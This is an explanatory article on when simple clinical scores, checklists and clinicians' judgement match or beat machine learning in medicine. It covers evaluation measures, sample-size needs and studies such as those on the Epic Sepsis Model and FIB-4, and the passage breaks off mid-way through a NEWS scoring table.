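# Where AI should not be used in medicine: when simpler tools or human judgement serve patients better

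## Clinical AI, simple clinical tools and how both are measured

Clinical AI is patient-care software that uses machine learning, in which a computer works out from past examples how inputs relate to an outcome. It includes language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Much simpler aids include scores that a nurse can add up by hand, checklists, written protocols, and the judgement of whoever is at the bedside. These serve patients as well as machine learning or better for some clinical problems, while AI has helped with others, such as reading mammograms. Telling these problems apart depends on how people measure the tools, and several common measures mislead anyone who does not know what they leave out.

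### What clinical AI does today

Most of the medical AI products that regulators have authorised read medical images. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the end of 2025, and radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from the last three years. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, put the total at over 1,600 by September 2026. These figures need some care because the FDA finds the devices mainly by looking for AI-related words in authorisation summaries, and it counts an updated version of an old product again.

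Risk models run inside the electronic patient record and use vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses to keep an updated estimate of a patient's risk. Two that appear often in the research come from Epic Systems, an American company that sells record software to hospitals. The Epic Deterioration Index estimates how likely an inpatient is to get dangerously worse. The Epic Sepsis Model flags possible sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Many such decision tools fall outside the FDA's device review (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026), so the totals above exclude them.

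*Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a summary of a Stanford–Harvard review of the field, describes newer systems built on language models. Some draft clinicians' notes and route patients' messages. Others are chatbots that triage symptoms or answer questions about medicines without professional oversight. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess and monitor devices built on generative AI.

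### The simpler alternatives

A clinical score is a published formula, or a sum of points from a few measurements, that a clinician can work out by hand. A typical example is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians. A nurse gives points for how far the patient's breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness are from normal, adds more if the patient is on oxygen, and calls for help when the total is high. NEWS and other early warning scores flag hospital patients who may soon need intensive care or die. The Epic Deterioration Index has the same purpose, but it is a trained model. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that the index recalculates every 15 minutes, but that Epic has not made public its structure, its parameters or how it was trained. Anyone who doubts a NEWS total,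 by contrast, can look up the rules and redo the sum.

Other aids guide staff without predicting anything. Record systems have long offered reminders, guidelines, order sets and documentation templates, which Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists among the conventional forms of decision support. A checklist makes a team confirm that it has done each step. A protocol specifies in advance what staff will do when a given sign appears. A default order is already selected on the ordering screen unless the doctor changes it, which works because busy people mostly leave defaults alone.

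The clinician's own judgement draws on things the record may not hold, such as how the patient looks this morning compared with last night, or what the patient is willing to go through. It also includes the decision to wait. A hospital thinking of buying a deterioration model can therefore compare it with clinicians' judgement and more frequent nursing rounds, as well as with a rival score.

### A boundary in dispute

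Some products sold as AI are logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. The sum is z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where each x is a measurement such as age or heart rate and each b is a weight estimated from past patients, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Rounding the weights to whole numbers gives something close to a clinical score. If a computer picks the measurements from a long list and tunes the settings for the best predictions, many people will call the result machine learning, although the equation is the same.

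Whether a result counts for or against AI can depend on how the model is labelled. In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish statistical logistic regression, in which researchers choose the predictors beforehand on clinical grounds, from the machine-learning version, in which an algorithm makes much of that choice from the data. They criticise many studies for calling any penalised regression machine learning. A penalised regression shrinks its weights to avoid fitting noise. The first Epic Sepsis Model was a penalised logistic regression, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* classes it as machine learning.

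Lawmakers have not settled what counts as AI either. Apart from its rules for general-purpose AI models, the European Union's AI Act covers software only if it is an "AI system". The European Commission explains how it interprets that term in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). One paragraph excludes systems that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exempt regression itself or only software that makes regression run faster. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued against the exemption in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), reading the Act as covering logistic regression. Elsewhere the Commission counts early expert systems for diagnosis as AI, although they were hand-coded with doctors' knowledge and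 learned nothing from data. European law may therefore treat such a program as AI but exclude a regression fitted to a million patients. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

Since January 2025, certified health record software in the United States has had to come with 31 facts about each predictive tool in it, including the data the tool learned from and how well it performs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology removed that requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Nonalgorithmic explains that from December 28, 2026, a hospital that wants those facts will have to demand them in its own contract.

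### Three claims that people run together

People who argue for restraint with clinical AI may mean any of these:

1. A simpler tool does as well.
2. The AI tool does not improve care, or does more harm than good.
3. A person should decide, however accurate the machine is.

For *Physicians’ and Machine Learning Researchers’ Perspectives on Ethical Issues*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 researchers and doctors in 2020 and 2021. They used the interviews to draw up questions for teams to ask before they build anything, including "Can this problem be solved without AI or ML?" One physician asked in quick succession whether machine learning makes a treatment more effective, whether anyone needs it, and when to refuse it because it could "do more harm than good". These questions are easy to confuse in conversation, but each requires different evidence.

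How well a tool appears to perform depends largely on the comparator, which is whatever a study tests it against. To show that a simpler tool does as well as AI, researchers run both on the same patients and compare the results. The simpler tool may do as well even when the AI is excellent. The result also depends on the type of data. Hu and colleagues find that machine learning is clearly better on images and free text, but that its advantage is uncertain on tabular data, which is patient information in rows and columns, such as ages, laboratory values and diagnosis codes.

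To show that an AI tool fails to improve care, researchers have to compare what happens to patients with and without it. A model may predict more accurately than every score used on a ward and still not improve care, because the staff have nothing useful to do with its warnings. A model that is only as accurate as a simple score can improve care if the ward had no score before.

The claim that a person should make a decision rests on consent, the law and who is accountable for the decision afterwards, so comparisons of accuracy are not evidence for or against it.

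Better models also affect the three differently. They can overturn a finding that a simpler tool does as well, at least where the limitation was the old model rather than the data. They reduce harm from wrong answers but do little about harm from right answers that nobody needed. An argument that a person must decide would still hold if the machine were perfect.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

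Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. A hospital might use a test that scores 90% on both to screen 10,000 patients, of whom 1% have the condition.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

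The test finds 90 of the 100 cases. It also flags a tenth of the 9,900 healthy patients, which is 990 people. Of the 1,080 patients flagged, 90 (8.3%) are true cases. That share is the positive predictive value, which is what a doctor looking at an alert most wants to know. Although the test is 90% accurate, it gives eleven false alarms for every true one.

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)), where the base rate is the share of the tested group who have the condition. If a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, half its flags are right when 10% of the group are ill, but only 8.3% are right when 1% are ill. At the 1% base rate, raising sensitivity to 100% increases the figure to only 9.2%, while raising specificity to 99% instead increases it to about 48%. Specificity matters more when a condition is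 rare because most people tested do not have it, and they produce most of the flags.

Plain accuracy, the share of patients a tool classifies correctly, is misleading here. The test classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 patients correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 9,900 correctly while missing every patient with the condition.

A tool with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In the example, a flag raises a patient's risk from 1% to 8.3%, which is a good reason for a nurse to take another look but a poor one for surgery. An evaluation of the tool therefore has to account for the harm a false alarm does, and a measure called net benefit does this by weighting false positives accordingly.

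### Ranking patients and giving them probabilities

Most risk models produce a number, and someone at the hospital has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to summarise performance across all thresholds in one figure. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

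The AUROC compares one ill patient with one well patient at a time, so it does not account for how rare the illness is. When the illness is rare, a model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have installed, on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, which is good by the usual standards, but its positive predictive value was low and staff faced a heavy load of alerts.

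The AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match what happens to patients. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk should go on to have the outcome. If the highest estimate from such a model is 40% and every estimate is doubled, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change, but a clinic that treats everyone above 15% will now treat people whose real risk is 8%. A model can also be well calibrated overall but unable to tell one patient from another, as when it gives every patient the average risk. Hu and colleagues report that in an earlier review of 71 studies comparing machine learning with logistic regression, 56 gave no information on calibration.

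Language models mostly answer in words, so researchers mark their answers, often to exam questions. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote such questions so that the correct choice became "none of the other answers", leaving the clinical reasoning unchanged. Accuracy fell in every leading system tested, by more than a third in some. Newer models have since replaced those systems and may well show a smaller drop, but exam marks still measure only how well a model answers exam questions.

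### Testing at a new hospital

Developers first test a model on patients much like those in its training data. External validation means testing it somewhere else, and performance often falls because another hospital has sicker or healthier patients, orders blood tests at different times, and records data differently. A model can learn patterns that come from one hospital's testing and recording practices as well as patterns that come from biology.

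Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first Epic Sepsis Model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic's model for predicting readmission fell only from 0.73 to 0.70 in outside tests. The pooled sepsis figure doesn't describe any particular hospital very well, because almost all the variation between sites was more than chance would produce. Individual outside results ran from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. To find out where it would fall in that range, a hospital has to run the model on its own patients.

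Even then, the result depends on whether the testers count predictions or hospital stays. A model that recalculates every 15 minutes makes 96 predictions a day for each patient. Some evaluators judge each prediction separately, while others take the highest score from the whole stay and check whether the patient ever developed sepsis. Under the second method, an alarm on Monday can count as a success even if the patient did not develop sepsis until Saturday.

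### From an accurate model to a better outcome

Accuracy describes how well a model's output matches the facts. An outcome is what happens to the patient, such as survival, disability, pain or days in hospital. Several things must go right before an accurate output improves an outcome. In the earlier example, if doctors had already spotted 60 of the 90 patients who were correctly flagged, the model could help only the other 30. If staff reach half of those 30 in time, and treatment makes a difference to one in three of the patients they reach, five patients benefit and 990 others have had a false alarm. These proportions are invented, but real ones would depend on the hospital and the treatment, and retraining the model would not change them.

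A default order can also improve care without predicting anything, because more patients receive a treatment that works. Some measurements fall between accuracy and outcome. Handler reports that when the Kenyan clinic group Penda Health ran an AI system in the background to review urgent-care visits, errors in diagnosis and treatment fell across tens of thousands of patients. Error rates are much closer to a patient's interests than an AUROC is, but they don't measure whether patients' health improved.

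The surest way to find out whether a tool helps patients is a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to care with the tool or without it. Such trials are scarce. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, published in 2024, cites a systematic review of automated early warning scores that found only one trial randomising individual patients. That trial showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. Most other studies compared a hospital before and after it switched the system on, so changes in staffing, the mix of patients or other treatments could also have affected the results. Few AI medical devices of any kind have been tested on patient outcomes, according to Lunde's *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

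## Why simple scores often match machine learning on patient records

Researchers can compare the accuracy of simpler tools and AI using old records, without running a trial. Sharma, Thompson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*, using 5,371 admissions to an Australian hospital, 1,024 of which led to another unplanned admission within 30 days. The simplest tool they tried was the LACE index, a clinical score of 0 to 19 points based on the length of the stay, whether the admission was urgent, the patient's other illnesses and recent visits to the emergency department. The other methods could use 32 variables, including blood results, frailty and social deprivation.

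| Method | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LACE index | Adds points for four facts | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | Weights the variables and adds them up | 0.62 |
| LASSO | Regression with a penalty that drops weak variables | 0.63 |
| Random forest | Averages many decision trees | 0.60 |
| Neural network | Passes the variables through layers of weighted connections | 0.60 |
| XGBoost | Adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors so far | 0.55 |

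XGBoost did significantly worse than regression, and the other differences could be due to chance. The study covered only one hospital in one year, and no method predicted readmission well. Some causes of readmission, such as a fall on the stairs, happen after discharge and cannot be found in the record, which limits how accurate any model can be.

### Crude weights

The classic argument for crude formulas comes from a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes called a weighted sum "proper" if a statistical procedure had chosen the weights to predict the outcome as well as possible, and "improper" if the weights were set some other way, such as making them all equal. Earlier research had shown that proper sums beat expert intuition at predicting a number, such as a student's later grades, from other numbers. Dawes presented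 evidence that improper sums beat intuition too.

Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's best-known example, a rule that predicts a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In one dataset, the rule correctly classified all 12 unhappy couples and 28 of the 30 happy ones. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the rule's predictive power came from choosing two good things to count.

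A short calculation shows why the weights matter so little. Suppose two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are each standardised to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If the best weights are 2 and 1, the best score is B = 2x₁ + x₂. The crude score is E = x₁ + x₂.

- Variance of B = 2² + 1² + 2 × (2 × 1 × 0.5) = 7
- Variance of E = 1² + 1² + 2 × (1 × 1 × 0.5) = 3
- Covariance of B and E = (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) × 0.5 = 4.5
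- Correlation of B and E = 4.5 / √(7 × 3) = 0.98

B is the best score, so the part of the outcome it fails to predict has no correlation with x₁ or x₂. If it did, different weights would predict better. E is built from x₁ and x₂ alone, so it has no correlation with that part either, and its correlation with the outcome is 0.98 times B's. If B correlates 0.50 with the outcome, E correlates 0.49, so getting one weight wrong by a factor of two lowers the correlation by 2%.

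The same arithmetic shows when crude weights fail. If the best weights are 3 and 1, the correlation between E and B is 0.96. If x₂ is useless, so that the best weights are 1 and 0, it drops to 0.87. If x₂ protects patients and the best weights are 1 and −1, the correlation is zero. A crude score therefore depends on someone choosing relevant measurements and knowing which direction is bad. Doctors do know this for breathing rate and blood pressure.

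David Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) gives a general version, which statisticians call the flat maximum effect. If no weight is negative, the equal-weight score's correlation with any other weighted score cannot fall below a floor. That floor is the lowest of the predictors' average correlations with the whole set, counting each predictor's correlation of 1 with itself. Two predictors correlated at 0.5 have a floor of 0.75, and the examples above show that the true figure is usually well above it. Clinical measurements are often correlated because the same illness affects them, which raises the floor.

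Researchers estimate the best weights from a limited number of patients and get them somewhat wrong, an error the calculation ignored by assuming the best weights were known. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) explains that equal weights are biased but do not vary from one sample to the next, because nobody estimates them from the sample. Researchers already disagreed in 1978 about how often equal weights are the better choice. Wainer recommended them in almost any circumstance, while Pruzek and Frederick recommended them only in very limited ones. Wainer's advice is reasonable with a few hundred patients and a handful of related predictors, but with 100,000 patients there is little reason not to estimate the weights.

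### What more complexity can add

Dawes compared formulas with people, while Hand criticised the steady stream of new algorithms, each published with a table showing that it beat older ones. Hand argued that the first, simple steps of modelling provide most of the achievable accuracy, so later methods can add less than half of it.

To put numbers on one of Hand's examples, suppose every predictor correlates 0.5 with the outcome and 0.5 with every other predictor. Together, d predictors then explain 0.25d / (1 + 0.5(d − 1)) of the outcome's variance. One predictor explains 25%, two explain 33%, three 37.5% and four 40%. Ten explain only 45%, and no number of them would explain more than 50%. Each new predictor is as good as the first on its own, but the earlier ones already contain most of its information. The same is usually true when a hospital adds a twentieth blood test to a risk model.

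Complex models can also gain accuracy by capturing curves and interactions, such as a drug that is dangerous only in kidney failure. Hand accepts that few real problems are exactly linear, but notes that ill and well groups usually differ in their averages, so a straight line can achieve much of the separation between them. Score designers can also account for an obvious curve, as NEWS does by giving points for temperatures that are too low as well as too high.

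To measure how much is left over, Hand took ten datasets at random from a large collection. For each, Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates groups with a weighted sum, with the lowest error rate that anyone had published. The old method achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement over always guessing the commonest group, and in most cases more than 90%. Three of the datasets were medical:

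| Dataset | Error when always guessing the commonest group | Error of the linear method | Lowest published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (Pima) | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, a reply published alongside Hand's paper, interpreted the same table in the opposite way. In more than half of the ten datasets, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best one. A post office whose address reader makes twice as many mistakes pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail, even if both machines are far better than guessing. On the breast cancer data, the linear method misclassifies 38 patients in 1,000 and the best method misclassifies 26. Hand would say the linear method delivers 96% of the achievable gain, while Friedman would say it makes 46%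 more errors.

Friedman is right that errors harm patients, and that the percentage of achievable gain a method captures does nothing for them. Friedman also concedes that picking the best method for each dataset biases the comparison by an unknown amount. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand agrees that the field has made substantial advances and questions only whether a small advantage on a test dataset survives in use.

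### How many patients a model needs

A regression assumes that each variable steadily raises or lowers the risk. A flexible model has to learn from the data whether risk climbs smoothly with age or jumps at 70, and whether age matters more in smokers. Learning each of these patterns requires more patients. The limit is usually the number of events, meaning patients who had the outcome, because 10,000 records with 50 deaths contain only 50 examples of a death. Researchers therefore count events per variable.

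van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, enlarged three real groups of patients into artificial populations and trained models on bigger and bigger samples. Regression settled down at about 20 to 50 events per variable, while random forests and neural networks were still unstable at more than 200. A decade later Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, repeated the exercise on 16 datasets of 70,000 to a million records. They recorded how much data each method needed to come within 0.02 of the AUROC it reached on the full dataset.

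| Method | Median number of patients needed | Average events per variable |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 11 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 231 |
| XGBoost | 9,960 | 205 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 342 |

A random forest needed 21 times as many events per variable as regression. These figures describe how much data each method needs to approach its own best result, and regression's best was usually the lowest. XGBoost came first or tied for first on 14 of the 16 full datasets, with an average lead over regression of 0.028. Most of that lead comes from the half of the datasets that were artificial. On the eight that appear to be real, the lead ranged from 0.005 to 0.022. Silvey and Liu also left the machine learning methods on their default settings, and they warn that well-tuned ones can beat regression even with fewer than 5,000 patients.

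In a simulation of ambulance triage, machine learning did no better than regression. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* used trauma registries to train both methods to decide which injured patients needed a specialist centre. In the American data, regression was stable at 25 events for each quantity it had to estimate, while XGBoost needed 1,000. Once XGBoost had that many, the two made almost the same mistakes.

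Many clinical datasets are far below these sizes. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 review of models for women who had diabetes in pregnancy, found studies with as few as 75 participants and only one that had calculated its sample size properly. *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of models for spinal cord compression in the neck, includes a study that started with 1,032 candidate variables and 151 patients. With that many variables, some will match the outcome by chance. Zhao and colleagues recommend models built on age, symptom duration and a standard disability score, but this is their judgement of a weak literature rather than the result of a head-to-head test. They rated the analysis in all 12 studies at high risk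 of bias.

Regression can also be unreliable in small samples. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which 73% of clinical regression models used fewer patients than the recommended minimum. A hospital that adopts a published clinical score avoids this problem because it doesn't have to fit a model to its own patients, though it should still check that the score works on them.

### When the patients change

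Hand also argues that, after training, a model's fine details are the most likely to be out of date or specific to one place, while broad patterns, such as older patients faring worse, tend to last.

Hand's demonstration used loans from a British bank. A decision tree and a linear method both learned from early customers to predict which borrowers would default. The tree was better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, and the bank would have had to wait that long to learn who had repaid, so it could not have started using either model until about when the tree's lead faded. Medicine has the same delay. A model of five-year cancer survival has to learn from patients who began treatment at least five years ago, some of them with drugs that doctors no longer use.

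Wrong labels also make real differences between patients look smaller, so a model needs more data to find them. A record may carry a diagnosis code that a clerk chose for billing, or lack one for a condition that nobody noticed. If 5% of patients in each group have the wrong label, a group whose true risk is 2% will appear to have a risk of 6.8% (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%), and a group whose true risk is 98% will appear to have a risk of 93.2%.

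Friedman accepted that all this happens but saw no reason why older methods should be immune. Modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they follow the training data, and a developer who expects change can turn it down. The first Epic Sepsis Model supports his view. It was a penalised regression, yet it did much worse in outside tests than in the company's own figures. A simple equation may work better in new settings, but using regression does not guarantee that it will.

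### The 2019 meta-regression

For years, the main evidence on whether these arguments hold in practice was a 2019 meta-regression by Christodoulou and colleagues. A meta-regression pools results from many studies and examines whether features of the studies explain why the results differ. In its 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression in AUROC.

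Hu and colleagues set out the limits of this finding. It covers only AUROC, and only one of the studies reported how useful the predictions would be for decisions. More than half did not make clear how they had tuned their machine learning models, so some of those models may have been poorly tuned. The analysis also did not test whether sample size or the number of predictors explained the results, so a hospital with a million records cannot learn from it whether the average applies there.

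The comparisons at high risk of bias did favour machine learning. Al-Hindawi, Abdulaal and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, present this as a possible strength of the technique. More likely, loose methods, such as choosing a model's settings on the same patients used to test it, inflate the measured performance of flexible models most. The meta-regression is also dated, because it covers methods in use before 2019 and the models people now propose for tabular data work differently.

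### FIB-4 against newer models

FIB-4 is a clinical score for scarring of the liver. Doctors use it in people with fatty liver disease to decide who needs further tests, because the definitive test is a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a piece of liver with a needle. The formula is:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

AST and ALT are enzymes that leak into the blood from damaged cells. Platelets are blood cells that help clotting, and their number tends to fall as the liver scars. For a 60-year-old with an AST of 40, platelets of 200 and an ALT of 36, the score is (60 × 40) / (200 × √36) = 2,400 / 1,200 = 2.0. That is above the usual cut-off of 1.3, so the doctor would order a second test, such as a scan of the liver's stiffness. On a logarithmic scale, the formula is a weighted sum of age, AST, platelets and ALT, with weights of 1, 1, −1 and −½, which is close to the kind of model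 Dawes had in mind.

Angelakis, De Vito and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis*, tested whether newer models could get more out of the same measurements. They trained the models on 486 patients in China who had had biopsies, and tested them on 147 patients in Malaysia and 97 in India. One model was a small neural network with 354 adjustable numbers, and another was TabPFN, a tabular foundation model with about seven million. Developers train such a model in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. It can then use a table of patients with known outcomes to predict a new patient's outcome without further training. Each model received age, AST, ALT, platelets and the FIB-4 score.

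| Method | AUROC in Malaysia | AUROC in India |
|---|---|---|
| FIB-4 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Small neural network | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| TabPFN | 0.81 | 0.69 |

FIB-4 came first in one country and last in the other, but the groups are too small for either result to be reliable. In India, for example, the plausible ranges for FIB-4 (0.49 to 0.74) and the neural network (0.59 to 0.80) overlap. The paper's abstract gives different figures, in which the neural network beats FIB-4 in both countries (0.77 against 0.75, and 0.67 against 0.60). Those figures use a single cut-off for each method, 1.3 for FIB-4 and a 50% probability for the models, so they depend on whether the cut-off suits the patients. In Malaysia, the network's probabilities also differed from the observed rates by an average of 21 percentage points.

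The study also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, which had to answer "advanced fibrosis" or "no advanced fibrosis" from the same five numbers and the 1.3 cut-off, without giving an explanation. At a fixed cut-off it scored 0.73 in Malaysia and 0.57 in India, slightly below FIB-4 in both. Extra training on the Chinese patients raised this to 0.75 and 0.63, level with FIB-4 in Malaysia and slightly above it in India. Today's much stronger language models might do better if allowed to reason, but they would still have only the same five numbers to work from.

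The comparison does not include logistic regression. Angelakis and colleagues mention an earlier study of the same patients in which a regression on routine markers did better than FIB-4. FIB-4 may therefore have performed poorly in India because its fixed weights do not suit every population, which a hospital could correct with a refitted regression.

### What tabular foundation models change

Tests on general collections of tables are more favourable to the new models. In *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, reports that the model beat carefully tuned tree methods on a standard benchmark of 51 datasets. It also beat XGBoost on default settings on every small and medium-sized classification table. Few of these comparisons are much use to a hospital, because they cover many industries and mainly compare the model with tree methods, while a hospital needs to know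 how far the model beats a regression on its own patients.

*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares prediction methods using patient records throughout. The foundation models ranked near the top on 12 small and medium-sized datasets. On two large American collections of intensive-care records, tree methods ranked above them, and several neural networks designed for tables ranked below logistic regression. The researchers then added a component that selects the most relevant past patients for the foundation model to use, and one model with this addition ranked first on the large collections as well. The rankings do not show how large the differences were, and the researchers developed the winning method themselves.

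In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the layers in each of eight tabular foundation models with one linear step. Across 163 general datasets, the median loss of AUROC was at most 0.002. This bears on Hand's argument, because most tables seem not to need the long chains of computation that these networks provide. It does not show that simple regression would do as well, since the best of the halved models still beat tuned tree methods.

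Foundation models weaken the argument that simple scores match machine learning because datasets are small. A random forest needs hundreds of events per variable because it learns only from the dataset it is given. A foundation model has already learned patterns from other tables, and it does best on the small datasets where regression used to be the safe choice. The argument that patient records lack important information still holds, because earlier training cannot supply a measurement that nobody took. A hospital with a few hundred patients now has good reason to compare a foundation model with its regression and its clinical score on the same patients before choosing one.

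### Where machine learning clearly wins

FIB-4 works because each of its inputs means something by itself, whereas a single pixel in a chest scan matters only in relation to thousands of others. Nobody can write down in advance which combinations of pixels indicate pneumonia. Al-Hindawi and colleagues explain that neural networks succeed here because real scans are a tiny, highly structured subset of all possible pixel arrangements. A network can therefore learn a few complicated features that describe scans well, while a regression requires a researcher to specify the features first.

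The same goes for heart tracings and other signals, where the shape of the wave holds the information, and for free text, where "no sign of cancer" and "sign of cancer" share most of their words. Hu and colleagues say machine learning is also strong on records that follow many variables over time.

Very large sets of patient records can also favour machine learning, even though the data are in tables. Al-Hindawi and colleagues describe a model that predicted sudden kidney injury from the records of 703,782 adults, with 3,599 variables at each step. Regression performed worst, tree methods did better, and neural networks that process events in order did best. With so many patients, sample size is no longer a problem, and the order of events provides information that a single row of current values omits. For example, a kidney marker that has doubled since yesterday is more worrying than one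 that has been high for years.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many complex models in a hurry. Al-Hindawi and colleagues report that when another team tried many of the published models on its own patients, a simple regression on age and blood oxygen performed best.

Image models can learn to use irrelevant details without anyone noticing. Al-Hindawi and colleagues describe a skin cancer network that had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of melanoma, presumably because doctors measure the moles that worry them. A score with four named inputs can't use a hidden cue like this, because its users can see every input.

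### Rudin's case for models that people can read

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that readable models should replace black boxes wherever the stakes are high. A black box is a model that is secret or too complicated for a person to follow. Developers often add a second, simpler model to explain its outputs. Rudin objects that this explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, the doctor cannot tell which patients are affected.

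Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. When a table's columns are meaningful and the data is well prepared, the difference is usually small. When many different models predict about equally well, a readable one is likely to be among them. Readable models also make mistakes easier to catch. If someone types a platelet count of 20 instead of 200, the FIB-4 score in the example above comes out at 20 instead of 2, and a doctor who knows the formula can see which number to check. Rudin does not object to machine learning itself, and has worked on algorithms that search for the most accurate short score.

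Defenders of black boxes have several answers. Al-Hindawi and colleagues point to better explanation tools, such as one that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Researchers used this tool to show anaesthetists in real time which factors were raising a patient's risk of low oxygen. Such explanations help a doctor look for errors, but Rudin's objection still applies because they simplify the model. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that careful testing matters more than whether anyone can explain the result. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London's argument is stronger for a model that has been carefully tested than for one that a hospital has just bought.

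Regression is also harder to interpret than its supporters suggest. Al-Hindawi and colleagues, arguing for classical statistics, write that a larger weight means a more important variable. That is true only if the variables are on the same scale. Even then, when two variables are correlated, as the liver enzymes AST and ALT are, which one has the larger weight can change from one sample to the next while the predictions barely change.

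Rudin's argument is strongest for modest tables of meaningful measurements, where this section's evidence is also strongest, because a readable model loses little or no accuracy there. The argument is weaker for images, where a readable model can be much less accurate, and it would become weaker for tables if foundation models became clearly more accurate. Even when several models are equally accurate overall, the choice between them can matter a great deal to one patient. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study of blood clots in the leg, built two regressions, a random forest, a neural network and another machine learning model from the same data. The models performed about equally well across the whole group but gave some individuals very different risks.

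## Warning scores on hospital wards compared

Hospital wards offer the most direct comparison between simple tools and AI. Nurses measure each patient's vital signs several times a day, many hospitals turn the readings into a score that warns of deterioration, and companies sell AI that predicts deterioration from the same records. Researchers have also run large trials of ward alerts, so the comparison can cover deaths as well as accuracy.

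### How NEWS and qSOFA turn vital signs into points

The table gives the points for each of the seven NEWS observations. The last column scores an invented patient two days after bowel surgery.

| Observation | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Example patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | 22 (2 points) |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less | 95% (1 point) |
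| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | | No (0 points) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more | 104 (1 point) |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more | 96 (1 point) |
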